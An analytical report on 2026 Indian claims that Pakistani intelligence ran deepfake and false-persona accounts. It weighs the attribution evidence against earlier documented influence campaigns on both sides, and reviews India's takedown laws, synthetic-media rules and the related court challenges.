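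The follow is very weak evidence. Ministers follow many kinds of accounts, and the victim was a Pakistani critic of her own government. PakVocals also doesn't appear in NewsMeter's table or among the accounts BOOM named.

A better example comes from March 2026, when @InsiderWB, one of the main accounts, posted a deepfake of the Indian opposition politician Shashi Tharoor praising Pakistan's diplomacy. Das (2026) found in *Deepfakes Of Tharoor, Ex Army Chief Target India's Defence And Diplomacy Strategies* that Ayesha Manzoor Wattoo, a director general at Pakistan's broadcasting regulator, shared it from a verified account. But she may have believed it was real, and a secret state operation would have some reason to avoid public links to officials.

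The Quint found an Instagram account that had shared a fake of an Indian general and had "ISPR" in its profile picture. This is weak evidence of a link to ISPR, because anyone can put those letters in a picture, and someone secretly working for ISPR would have good reason not to.

The accounts' involvement in Pakistan's own politics is stronger evidence. The network BOOM described circulated deepfakes in which Indian journalists seemed to report that politicians in Bihar had sent money to the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister. That story does little harm to India, but it helps Pakistan's government and army against their main domestic rival. It fits an operator loyal to the establishment, though such a person could be a party activist rather than an intelligence officer.

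Other accounts don't fit this picture well. One of NewsMeter's 13, @ShahzadYunasPTI, appears to have the initials of Khan's party in its name. DFRAC says another account, which claimed to be in Japan but operated from Pakistan, frequently abuses leaders of the PML-N. If the ISI runs every account on these lists, it is behind attacks on its own government. More likely, the lists mix accounts with different loyalties.

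Sharma and the unnamed officials are much more certain about who was behind the network than the fact-checkers who studied the accounts. Rebelo and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear who is behind this campaign", and The Quint referred to both "state and non-state" users.

### Other explanations

Volunteers could have made much of the network's content. Many Pakistanis were angry with India after the fighting of May 2025, and deepfakes are cheap to make. The Quint's examples include pages called "Pakistan Zindabad" ("long live Pakistan") and "Pak Vision", which are not disguised as Indian. Volunteers are a less likely explanation for the false personas, because keeping up an invented identity is tedious, though some people enjoy it.

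Money is another possible motive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who made thousands from Facebook pages that spread racist videos to British audiences. If a devout Muslim will post anti-Muslim videos for advertising revenue, a post's content is weak evidence of its maker's beliefs, and even weaker evidence of who employs them. A profit motive could also explain why the Indian fakes contradict one another.

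The November figures don't suggest a good business, however. At an illustrative rate of one dollar per thousand views, the 2.8 million views would have earned $2,800, or $28 per account over more than two months. That might still be worthwhile for one person running all the accounts, and the accounts may have earned more from posts the agencies didn't count. X also changed its revenue-sharing rules after the flood of AI war videos in March, according to ThePrint, and this may have made such work less profitable.

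Some of the accounts may be Indian. Investigators told Nanjappa in October that they were looking at a mix of Indian and Pakistani accounts, and plenty of Indians dislike their government. Officials respond that the ISI pays Indians to make such content. That may be true in some cases, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because Indian and Pakistani accounts alike then count as evidence of the ISI's work.

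More than one of these explanations could be true. The ISI might supply a few large accounts with videos and leave the rest to volunteers and people chasing views, which would be close to what *shah par* suggests.

### How far can the Indian sources be trusted?

The officials work for one side in the conflict, and their government gains if protests look foreign-made. In August one of them told Nanjappa that the people behind the Pakistani accounts hoped to use students to bring about "regime change". The students' complaint about the leaked exam paper is easier to dismiss if a hostile intelligence agency is stirring it up.

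The foreign ministry was more careful. In July it said it had "no information to share" about foreign funding of the protests. It did not use this obvious chance to accuse Pakistan, though it also objected to the claim that it had ruled foreign funding out. Its answer does not contradict the agencies, because the question was about money for the protesters rather than who ran the accounts. But anonymous officials can say things that a ministry may not be ready to say publicly.

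The agencies' best defence for withholding evidence is that they have to protect their methods. If they learned of the ISI's role from an informant or an intercepted call, publishing the evidence could expose the informant or end the interception. That is a good reason to withhold proof of ISI direction, but a poor one to withhold the account names, which anyone on the platform could see. The Army also regularly names accounts itself. With a list, outsiders could at least have checked the locations and timing.

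Hybrid CoE, the European centre that co-published Pamment and Smith's report, quotes them as arguing that people who hold secret evidence and want their attributions to seem apolitical "need open-source researchers to get better at what they do". They say this requires sharing information with those researchers.

Independent fact-checkers found much the same pattern as the agencies. The Quint debunked at least 16 claims from Pakistan-based accounts in two months, ten of them involving AI-generated videos, and BOOM and NewsMeter reached similar conclusions. These organisations also debunk fakes that favour India, so they aren't simply repeating the government's line. Their work makes the agencies' claims about location and coordination more believable, but it adds little support for the claim about the ISI, which none of them says it has proved.

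### Pakistan's response

Pakistan does not appear to have responded publicly to the November claim. The closest it has come is rejecting a different accusation, made in August, when India's home minister, Amit Shah, said that security agencies had arrested more than 200 "terror operatives" linked to Pakistan. A Foreign Office spokesperson, Tahir Andrabi, called this part of a "malicious campaign" to distract from India's domestic security problems, according to ARY News' *Pakistan rejects Amit Shah claims over arrests in India* (2026).

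Pakistani media have made the same kind of accusation in return. On 23 July, a Delhi police officer said that intelligence teams had identified more than 400 Pakistani accounts. Two days later, the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News published *RAW Exposed* (2026), which accused India's foreign intelligence agency of manipulating social media against Pakistan.

Pakistan's silence about the November claim is not an admission, since officials in Islamabad may never have seen an article in one Hindi newspaper, or may have thought it not worth answering. A denial would not have settled much either, because Pakistan would presumably deny the charge even if it were true.

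## What similar operations have been documented on each side?

Covert online campaigns have promoted both India and Pakistan for years, and investigators have traced at least one on each side to that country's army. In both of those cases, the decisive evidence was data that only a platform had. Most other investigations identified only a company or a country, or did not identify who was responsible.

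### Campaigns linked to the two armies

On 1 April 2019, Facebook removed 103 pages, groups and accounts from Facebook and Instagram. It said people linked to the network were employees of ISPR and had tried to hide their identities. Facebook did not publish its evidence, but shortly before the removal it gave the names of the pages to DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington.

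DFRLab could see what the pages posted but not who ran them. Several praised the army, ISPR and its director general, Major General Asif Ghafoor. Some posed as Kashmiri activist groups and used memes that seemed to come from the same template, and one posed as a local news outlet in Gilgit-Baltistan, in Pakistani-held Kashmir. DFRLab concluded that this evidence was consistent with Facebook's finding but could not fully confirm it, so even the best-documented case against Pakistan's military depends on trusting Facebook.

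There is some reason to trust it, because Facebook acted against Indian networks at the same time. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Spam From India and Pakistan* (Gleicher, 2019) announced the removal of 687 pages and accounts linked to people in the IT cell of India's Congress party. Facebook also removed 15 pages, groups and accounts that it linked to Silver Touch, an Indian IT firm. Dawn's *Facebook takes sweeping action against networks in Pakistan, India* reported that the Silver Touch network included a page with 2.6 million followers and had spent about $70,000 on advertising.

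The Pakistani pages had more than 3 million followers between them, though many people probably followed more than one. Some dated back to 2010 or 2011. Their posts got few reactions for pages with so many followers. The largest page had 1.6 million followers, but its posts typically got a few hundred or a few thousand reactions.

In the Indian case, Twitter gave researchers data in August 2022 on 1,198 accounts it had suspended. In *My Heart Belongs to Kashmir*, Grossman, Tianshi and colleagues (2022) found accounts whose operators claimed to be proud Kashmiris and relatives of Indian soldiers. The accounts praised the Indian Army and criticised the Pakistani and Chinese militaries. Two were dedicated to targeting specific people the operators saw as enemies of the Indian government.

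Twitter said only that the network probably came from India, and the Stanford researchers did not name an operator. In 2023, the Washington Post reported that Facebook's investigators had used location data to trace some accounts to a building in Srinagar belonging to the Army's Chinar Corps, according to The Wire's *Report details how Army used fake accounts to target Kashmiri journalists*. The forged removal order in October 2026 targeted the commander of the Chinar Corps, also called the 15th Corps.

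Neither platform had announced this. *My Heart Returns to Kashmir* (Colaianni, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2024) cites disclosures by Twitter's former head of trust and safety, which suggest that the company stayed silent because it feared for its employees' safety. Meta reportedly stayed silent too, and delayed removing the accounts. A platform's silence about who ran a network is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know. The platform that hosted the November accounts could also know who ran them, if it has investigated them at all.

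Colaianni and colleagues, at Clemson University in South Carolina, also found newer accounts on Facebook and X that looked like the same campaign starting again. The accounts claimed to be from the same places, used similar pictures and made identical arguments. The team also described a pro-Pakistani operation on X.

### Networks without a proven sponsor

On 31 August 2020, Facebook removed a larger network from Pakistan: 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups. It attributed them to individuals in Pakistan and did not name an institution. *Reporting for Duty*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study, describes how the network encouraged people to mass-report critics of Islam and the Pakistani government, apparently to get Facebook to suspend them. The network also posted in English and Hindi about the Indian military and India's handling of the pandemic, according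 to Dawn's *Facebook removes network of accounts, pages 'operated from Pakistan'*.

The two Pakistani removals are easy to confuse because the number 103 appears in both. For example, *Social Cybersecurity and Network Analysis of Pakistani Influence Operations Targeting India* (Sudhakar, 2024) dates the ISPR removal to 2020, but Facebook did not link the 2020 network to ISPR.

In September 2024, the American company NewsGuard exposed a pro-India network of at least 500 accounts on Facebook and 904 on X. Dimitriadis (2024) reported in *NewsGuard Uncovers Massive India-Aligned Network Using AI and Fake Accounts* that the accounts published as many as ten identical posts a day, often simultaneously. Dozens of them used Muslim-sounding names such as Khan and Bhat to praise India's policy in Kashmir, whereas the accounts in the November 2026 claim allegedly used Hindu names. Twenty accounts also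 left admiring comments about General Dwivedi when he became army chief, a year before deepfakes of him became common.

NewsGuard suspected a link to the Indian Army because of the accounts' themes and their promotion of pro-army pages. This evidence is contextual, and patriotic volunteers could have run similar accounts. Dimitriadis acknowledged that NewsGuard could not say who was responsible. The evidence of AI use is also limited. A detection tool rated the text of the posts "highly likely" to be AI-generated, and Dimitriadis described it in Dark Reading's *Indian Army Propaganda Spread by 1.4K AI-Powered Social Media Accounts* (2024) as bland, with awkward English and unfinished sentences, but people can write that way without AI. Most of the posts were propaganda rather than provable falsehoods.

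The network had run for three years before NewsGuard found it, perhaps because hardly anyone engaged with it. Meta said it had acted against a cluster of accounts and pages. X's press office sent an automatic reply.

*Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future, describes two networks active during the conflict of April and May 2025. The company named the pro-India network Hidden Charkha and the pro-Pakistan one Khyber Defender. Hidden Charkha had more than 900 fake accounts. Over two years, its posts followed Indian office hours, with a pause between noon and one o'clock. This pattern looks like the work of paid staff, but it does not identify their employer.

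Khyber Defender had more than 300 accounts, and there is better evidence about who ran it. Many of its posts carried the logo of Team 64, a company and activist group in Pakistan's north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, and some accounts said they were posting on the group's behalf. Recorded Future attributed the content to Team 64 with high confidence but could not establish whether the government supervised either network.

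The accounts' history doesn't settle that question. They supported Imran Khan while he was prime minister and turned against him after he lost office in April 2022. This is consistent with an operator who takes instructions from the state, but also with one who backs whoever is in power. The same accounts campaigned for higher wheat prices and tobacco taxes, which is unusual work for an intelligence agency and might suggest that Team 64 had other clients.

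Khyber Defender's methods resemble those reported in autumn 2026. It was calling the Pahalgam attack a false flag by that evening, and three days later it was demanding the dismissal of Ajit Doval, whose name appears in Amar Ujala's tags. It also spread forged Indian military documents, including one about low morale and desertion. At least one had appeared earlier on an anonymous account, @War_Analysts, so the forger may have been outside the network.

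Recorded Future found little genuine engagement with either network and judged that both had almost certainly failed to shape public opinion. The pro-India networks that Clemson, NewsGuard and Recorded Future described were active at overlapping times, so some accounts may appear in more than one study, and adding the totals could overstate the size of the Indian effort.

### Fake news outlets and revived NGOs

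The longest-running of these campaigns began in 2005 and made little use of social media. It mainly tried to discredit Pakistan at the United Nations and the European Union, according to *Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab. In 2019 the group had identified 265 fake local news outlets serving Indian interests. A year later, it counted more than 750 outlets in 119 countries, more than 550 domain names and at least ten NGOs with UN accreditation.

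The operators took over the names of NGOs that had closed but were still entitled to speak at the UN. They sent people, often student interns, to Geneva to criticise Pakistan. One of the NGOs had previously represented the canned food industry. The former chairman of another seemingly attended a UN meeting in 2007, although he had died in 2006.

In Brussels, members of the European Parliament signed opinion articles for EU Chronicle, a magazine with fake journalists. The Indian news agency ANI reported on these articles as if they came from an independent publication, and hundreds of fake local news sites repeated the coverage. Indian readers could then conclude that criticism of Pakistan was widespread in Europe.

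Machado and colleagues relied heavily on domain registration records, which connected the sites to an Indian business, the Srivastava Group. Outsiders could check these records, unlike Facebook's login data. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament, disputed parts of the report. EU DisinfoLab amended some details about him but pointed out that he had not contested central evidence that his think tank's domain was registered with an email address used throughout the operation.

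The investigation held the Srivastava Group responsible and said ANI had amplified its work. It did not show that the Indian government had directed either of them. Machado and colleagues expected Pakistani officials to use their findings, and warned that one side's "dodgy influence campaigns" do not mean the other side has none.

ANI also posted the original clips that exposed three of the four autumn deepfakes. The clips are still good evidence, since inventing an entire interview is much harder than calling an obscure magazine independent. But ANI's record is a reason to look for a second copy of each clip, as Anika K did for Rajnath Singh's speech.

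Kaul (2021), in *Bogus fact-checking site amplified by dozens of Indian embassies on social media*, showed that Press Monitor, a Toronto company, ran India Vs. Disinformation, a site that posed as an Indian fact-checker and promoted the Indian government. Dozens of embassies and consulates shared its articles from verified accounts. This is a much stronger pattern of official involvement than one Pakistani official sharing one deepfake, but it doesn't prove that the government controlled the site.

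### Pakistan's accusations of 2026

In March 2026 Pakistan was accused online of helping the United States against Iran. *Coordinated Disinformation Network Targeting Pakistan Exposed*, a brief notice from Digital Rights Foundation, describes an alleged network of false Iranian personas run from India and Afghanistan. Some accounts supposedly created the claims, while others spread them and imitated Iranian public opinion. The notice refers to "investigations" and "experts" but names no investigator or account.

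In an August study for the same organisation, the Digital Rights Foundation, Khan and colleagues were more cautious about who was behind similar false stories that Pakistan was hosting American troops. Pakistani authorities had blamed agents from India and Afghanistan for fake news about the war, but Khan and colleagues wrote that the origin of the stories was still unclear.

In the second accusation, The Express Tribune's *Indian-funded propaganda network exposed* (2026) reported on 26 July that Pakistan had arrested a "facilitator" who used a digital marketing business to buy fake accounts and followers for an Indian intelligence agency. The network had supposedly gained millions of views for a misleading story about Kashmir. The article came from APP, Pakistan's state news agency, which cited only "media reports". It did not name the suspect or any of the accounts, or mention a charge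 or payment record.

An arrest could produce better evidence than a list of accounts, because a court might examine bank records and messages. For now, the Pakistani claim has much the same weaknesses as the Indian one. It cites a large number of views, gives no examples and alleges an unproven link to a foreign intelligence agency. It also links the suspect to the Joint Awami Action Committee, a protest movement in Pakistani-held Kashmir, just as Indian officials had linked Pakistani accounts to the student protests that month. India's claim is still more believable, because independent fact-checkers have found many Pakistani accounts doing roughly what the agencies described.

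### False posts during the fighting of May 2025

Two studies examined false posts from both countries during the conflict, but neither provides a way to tell how many came from covert networks. For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington. They started with claims that fact-checkers had examined, then searched for related hashtags and keywords, including Hindi and Urdu translations. This method finds well-known falsehoods but probably misses obscure ones. The report has separate chapters on India and Pakistan but does not give the number of posts from each.

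The Digital Rights Foundation, based in Pakistan, recorded about 1,100 posts. Khan and colleagues say most came from Indian accounts but give no figure. Their total includes hate speech as well as false claims, and they focused mainly on posts in English and Urdu. Their Indian data came from the Washington group, so the two studies are not independent.

The Indian majority may partly reflect the number of users, since India has far more people online and Pakistan had blocked X until the fighting began. A Pakistani organisation might also be more likely to notice Indian falsehoods, though this one criticised its own government too, accusing state-affiliated accounts of spreading unverified claims of victory.

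Much of the Indian material was published openly. Television channels broadcast false reports under their own names, and well-known influencers urged their followers to join in. Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers, wrote: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." On the night of 12 May, several such accounts published nearly identical posts about a radiation leak in Pakistan that had not happened. Khan, Raj and Khan considered these posts coordinated, though the accounts did not hide who they were.

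Neither study gives the share of posts that used AI. Khan, Raj and Khan found that old or unrelated footage was the most common type of false content on both sides. Yet Alam reported that 26 of the 32 cases (81%) NewsMeter examined after Operation Sindoor were AI-manipulated videos. NewsMeter's sample is small and reflects what its fact-checkers chose to investigate, so it is weak evidence about false posts in general.

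Indian accounts also shared deepfakes of Pakistani officers. One showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Its lip-syncing was almost perfect, according to Nighat Dad, the founder of the Digital Rights Foundation. She told the Australian broadcaster ABC that only the Urdu dialect and some words that Indians typically mispronounce gave it away. The Urdu words in deepfakes of Indian generals are a similar clue.

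The Washington study found Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate, on only 73 of 437 X posts, or about one in six. The AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views and no note. Some posts may have received notes later, because the study came out within weeks of the fighting.

The Digital Rights Foundation checked whether posts were still online instead of counting labels. When it published in August 2026, all the X posts it had documented from April and May 2025 were still up, but most of the TikTok videos and a large share of the Facebook and Instagram posts were gone. Posts by established Indian news channels on YouTube and Facebook had stayed up, while posts by individuals were more likely to disappear after someone reported them.

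### How the proof compares

| Case | Strongest evidence | Whom it points to | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2019 removal | Facebook's internal investigation | ISPR employees | Only what the pages posted |
| Kashmir accounts, 2022 | Facebook's location data | The Chinar Corps | No |
| Indian Chronicles | Domain registrations | The Srivastava Group | Yes |
| Khyber Defender | Logos and the accounts' own statements | Team 64 | Yes, if the posts survive |
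| NewsGuard's network | Identical posts | Unknown | Partly |
| Hidden Charkha | Posting times | Someone in India | Partly |
| Pakistan's 2026 accusations | Unsupported statements | India | No |
| The November network | The agencies' word | The ISI | No |

In these cases, public evidence led to private companies, while the links to the two armies came from Facebook's internal data. The November network's operators may also have carelessly left public clues like Team 64's logo, but nobody can look for them without the account names. Proof of a link to the ISI would probably have to come from the platform or an intelligence source.

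Past operations make it likely that people in Pakistan were running another campaign against India, using false Indian personas, in the autumn of 2026. People in Pakistan ran such networks in 2019, 2020 and 2025, and exposure doesn't seem to deter operators for long. On the Indian side, the group behind Indian Chronicles launched EU Chronicle after EU DisinfoLab had exposed its earlier work.

ISI involvement in any particular set of accounts is much less clear. Facebook tied one Pakistani network to military employees, but Recorded Future traced another to a company, and X thought the man with 31 hacked accounts was probably after money. These investigators could have missed a state sponsor, so these cases are not a reliable basis for estimating the odds of ISI involvement.

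Sudhakar, at Carnegie Mellon University, found another possible group of operators. Accounts identified as Pakistani, most of which supported Imran Khan's party, joined hashtags already popular in India, such as #ByeByeModi. Sudhakar found only messages against the BJP, despite expecting the accounts to inflame both sides of Indian politics. A language model classified the accounts as Pakistani, so some of the labels may be wrong. If most are right, many of the people attacking Modi from Pakistan support the main opponent of their own government.

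The sponsor of an operation may not be Pakistani even when the accounts appear to be. Alt News' *Narrative warfare* traced a false story about India seeking rare earths in Myanmar. Accounts that appeared to be Pakistani did most of the spreading on X and Facebook, in several coordinated rounds. But Margot Fulde-Hardy, an investigator at the network analysis company Graphika, found that the websites and other infrastructure behind the story partly overlapped with those of Spamouflage, a pro-China operation.

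## What can the Indian government and the platforms do, and at what cost?

Nobody appears to have reported any action against the November network. In its summary, Amar Ujala says the agencies identified the accounts but mentions no blocked accounts, deleted posts or police cases. In July, by contrast, the Delhi police announced within days of the first protests that more than 400 accounts had been blocked.

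The government may have acted without announcing it, since some Indian blocking orders are confidential. But when X withholds an account in one country, users there see a notice in place of the profile. If the agencies published the names of the November accounts, anyone in India could check within minutes whether X had withheld them.

The agencies may also have left the accounts running for 67 days to watch them, a common reason for investigators to hold back. That would not fit well with what an official said in July, when agencies were trying to get about 20 suspicious videos of uniformed men removed: "The longer it remains on social media, the greater the damage" (*Deepfake Threat*).

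### Public rebuttals

PIB Fact Check has checked claims about the central government since 2019. People send it suspicious posts, and it publishes verdicts on social media. The Army's fact-checking account does similar work for claims about soldiers, but neither can make a platform remove content.

The one real advantage official units have over The Quint or BOOM is that they can ask the people concerned. An outside fact-checker can find the original of an altered speech, but only the Army can check its own files to confirm that no order removing Lieutenant General Balbir Singh exists. Outsiders therefore often have to take such a denial on trust. People who already think the government lies about the Army have little reason to accept it, and they are presumably the most likely to believe the fake.

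Neither unit appears to publish figures on how many people who see a fake also see the rebuttal. Comparing view counts would reveal little, because the two posts could have entirely different audiences. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. Indian officials have a similar worry about small towns.

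A rebuttal requires few resources, and a mistaken one does limited harm because the disputed post stays up. The units could make their rebuttals more persuasive by always linking to the full original recording, as PIB Fact Check did for General Pande. Other fact-checkers could then share the recording too.

### Two legal routes to removal

The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives the government two ways to get a post taken down. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes both.

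Section 69A lets the central government order a platform to block content on specified grounds, including India's defence, the security of the state and public order. Under 2009 rules, a committee examines each request, and the author should get a chance to respond if the government can identify them. In an emergency, the government can block first and send the case to the committee within 48 hours. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015, partly because of these safeguards.

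Government blocking orders can be fast and very broad. On 8 May 2025, the day after Operation Sindoor began, X announced that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in the country, including those of international news organisations. X complied but objected that in most cases the government had not specified which posts broke the law. The rules also keep the orders confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the accounts spread Pakistani propaganda and how many belonged to ordinary critics.

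The other route, section 79, relies on the threat of losing safe harbour, which normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses that protection for a post if the government notifies it that the post is being used to break the law and it fails to remove the post. The platform is formally free to leave the post up, but few companies would risk prosecution over a user's video.

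Many of these notices go through Sahyog, a portal that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre set up under the Home Ministry. It connects officials to platforms, so a police force doesn't have to find the right address at each company.

Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to comply with a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a government summary, lists this and the other deadlines. The draft that the ministry published for comment in October 2025 did not include the three-hour limit, according to Telecomlive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours*, so the public had no opportunity to comment on it.

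The three-hour deadline starts only when the platform receives the notice. Before that, someone has to find the post, decide that it is unlawful and get an authorised officer to sign the notice. Several accounts posted the forged order about Balbir Singh between 9:22 pm and 11:22 pm. If an officer had sent a notice covering all the posts as soon as the last one appeared, the platform could have left them up until 2:22 am, five hours after the first post. By then other people could have copied the image to WhatsApp, where the notice would have no effect.

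A quicker option for deepfakes is a complaint from the person depicted, because platforms have two hours to act on complaints about impersonation or morphed images. General Seth or a representative could presumably have complained about the cow urine video directly, without government certification. It is not publicly known whether any of the officers has tried this.

### The rules on synthetic media

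The February 2026 amendment also created India's first detailed rules on "synthetically generated information", which means audio and video made or altered with a computer that is likely to pass for a real person or event. The legal publisher SCC Online (2026) describes two levels of duty.

Companies that offer AI tools must try to stop users from making certain kinds of content, including false documents and anything that depicts a real person's voice, actions or statements in a way that could deceive others. A deepfake of a general admitting defeat falls into this group. Lawful AI content must carry a clear label and, where feasible, permanent metadata identifying the tool. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic before it goes live, and use technical measures to check the answer.

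The labelling duty will do little against deliberate deception. A person running a false persona will answer "no" when asked whether a post is AI-generated, and the platform then has to rely on detectors, which make the errors described earlier. Someone in Pakistan can also avoid the label by using a freely available model. The rules may do more to limit the innocent spread of fakes, because an Indian user who uses a commercial app to make an AI joke about a general will now produce a labelled file.

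Many false posts also fall outside the rules. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, reads them as probably not covering text alone, unless it amounts to a false document or electronic record. On that reading, here is how they apply to the seven autumn claims:

- The four altered videos are covered.
- The forged order about Balbir Singh is covered if AI produced it, as the Army says.
- The plain-text rumour about General Seth is probably not covered.
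- The old drill video is not covered, because nobody altered it.

The government could still try to remove the last two with an ordinary notice, but it would have to show they were unlawful, which is harder than showing they were false.

The government also has its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). Their accuracy is not publicly known, and someone whose video is wrongly flagged might never learn why it was removed.

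### What happened in Maharashtra

The best example of these powers in use is the response to the July protests over the exam leak. Maharashtra's cyber police identified more than 500 profiles, many linked to Pakistan and other countries, spreading deepfakes, cloned voices and other manipulated material. The authorities blocked hundreds of accounts and posts, and police registered criminal cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Disinformation During CJP Protests in Maharashtra*. That entry is an AI-written summary of news reports, so its details deserve some caution.

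The summary doesn't give the number of Pakistani profiles or separate the blocked accounts from the blocked posts. It also leaves the legal route unclear. Only the central government can issue a section 69A order, so the state police probably sent notices under section 79 or asked the central government to act.

Blocks like these usually apply only in India. If X withholds an account there, its operator in Lahore can keep posting to the same followers abroad, and people in India may still be able to see the account through a VPN. Other users can download the videos and repost them, and each copy then needs its own notice.

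The operator can also start again with new accounts. Replacing 500 would take about a day and a half at the rate that unnamed officials described to Nanjappa in October. The new accounts would have no followers, though, so blocking an established account does deprive the operator of an audience.

A criminal case does even less to stop an operator abroad. India has no extradition treaty with Pakistan, and Pakistan would be very unlikely to hand over someone for mocking the Indian Army. Criminal cases could matter more for any profiles that turned out to be Indian, so it would be useful to know how many there were.

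Still, withholding an account in India hides it from the people it is meant to influence. If a fake could start a riot that evening, hiding the fake for one night may be enough to prevent it.

### What X can do

X already has rules against most of what Indian fact-checkers have described. Its policy on manipulated media covers deceptively altered videos that are likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm, but allows satire that does not mislead people about what is real. Other rules prohibit using fake accounts to make a post look popular. X can label a post, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account worldwide.

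Suspension is the strongest of these measures because it applies in every country and the operator loses the account and all its followers. X is also better able than the police to find all of an operator's accounts, as it did with the 31 hacked accounts in March 2026.

X's record on the accounts India complained about is poor, or at least hard to follow. According to BOOM, India asked X to withhold several accounts, including @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam. Yet @InsiderWB and @Hawkss_eye appeared in Alphonso's study of the July 2026 deepfakes. X has not publicly explained whether it restored these accounts or only hid them from Indian users.

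Community Notes are a gentler option. X shows a note under a post only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X also notifies people who had already liked, reposted or replied to the post, so a note can reach some of those who were fooled, which an ordinary fact-check rarely does. But raters take time to agree, and on a dispute between India and Pakistan they may never do so. Most of the false posts in the Washington study of May 2025 had no note. Raters are probably more likely to agree on a note that links to ANI's original clip than on one about who won an air battle.

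The account-location panel helps only users who open a profile, and few people scrolling through a feed will. X could show the country beside every post, but that would put people who depend on anonymity at more risk.

Cutting off payments should deter people who post for money, but it would not affect patriotic volunteers or people on an ISI salary. X tightened its revenue-sharing rules in March.

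India is considering changes to section 79 that would remove platforms' "blanket protection" and could make them liable for content that their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). This would at least target recommendation, which is the right stage because a deepfake that platforms don't recommend has a small audience. But a company facing that liability might well recommend less political material of any kind.

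### The danger to critics, satire and protest

The main objection to all the legal powers is that officials can use them just as easily against Indians who are telling the truth.

Ashwine Kumar Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports on notices against journalists, activists and political parties. X forwarded two police notices to Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, about videos he had posted. One showed a Hindutva activist announcing plans to perform a Hindu ritual at an Islamic seminary. The other showed Hindu pilgrims blocking a highway, and the police claimed that this post promoted violence. Nobody seems to have argued that either video was fake. Gupta argues that the police should pursue people who make hate speech rather than those who report it.

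According to Gupta, inspectors sent both notices, and senior officers in the two districts told Gupta they knew nothing about them. Since 15 November 2025, the rules have required a police officer of at least deputy inspector general rank, several levels above inspector, to issue such notices. Digital India, a government website, presents this change as a safeguard that ensures removal is "transparent, proportionate and accountable". A more senior officer elsewhere may have approved the notices to Gupta, but if not, the safeguard failed within nine months of taking effect.

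Singh also reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, or more than 220 a day. That was nearly three times as many as a year earlier. The figure includes every kind of legal restriction, so it doesn't measure how much criticism was censored. The three-hour deadline came later, so it cannot have caused the increase.

The three-hour deadline could make matters worse. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Pramod Kumar Singh, 2026) describes the worry that platforms will rely on automated systems to meet it and delete satire and political commentary. Obvious satire should fall outside the definition of synthetic content because nobody would mistake it for a real event, but a moderator in another country who doesn't know Hindi may not recognize it as satire in the time allowed.

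Under the amended rules, a platform can lose its safe harbour if it leaves an unlawful post up, but not if it removes a post to comply with the rules. A cautious company will therefore delete posts it is unsure about.

The July videos showed men in army uniform. If one of them was a real soldier with a real complaint, removing his video quickly would have silenced him and made it harder for anyone else to find out whether he was genuine.

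### The court cases

Indian judges have disagreed about how much power the government has over online posts. In 2023 the government amended the IT rules so that an official fact-check unit could label posts about the central government's business "fake or false or misleading". A platform that kept such a post up would have risked its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split in January 2024, and that September a third judge found the rule unconstitutional, partly because its terms were vague.

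PIB Fact Check survived because the ruling was about forcing platforms to act on the government's verdicts, not about publishing them. The critics' central worry, that the government would judge claims about itself, also applies to Sahyog. However, a Sahyog notice has to allege that a post is unlawful, while the fact-check unit only needed to call it false or misleading. How much that requirement protects people depends on how carefully officials apply it.

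X, however, lost its challenge to Sahyog. The company argues that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals, and that they must use section 69A with its safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025, partly because X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. X has appealed, and so has DigiPub, an association of Indian news publishers, against which that reason is much weaker.

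X's argument seems strong on the practical point, since an officer who can get a post removed in three hours with a notice has little reason to go through a committee. The best counterargument is that a notice only tells a platform what the government thinks the law requires, and the platform can ignore it and defend the post in court. But platforms don't often do this, which makes the counterargument less convincing.

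On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted four cases over the Sahyog portal in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts while it considered the government's request to hear them itself (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional (Hindustan Times, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*, 2026). In September the Bombay court also indefinitely adjourned Kamra's case against Sahyog (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). There appears to have been no final ruling by early December.

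The order stopped the lawsuits but left the portal running, so in practice the delay favours the government. X is also fighting a Gujarat High Court direction to join Sahyog and in August asked the court to modify it, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

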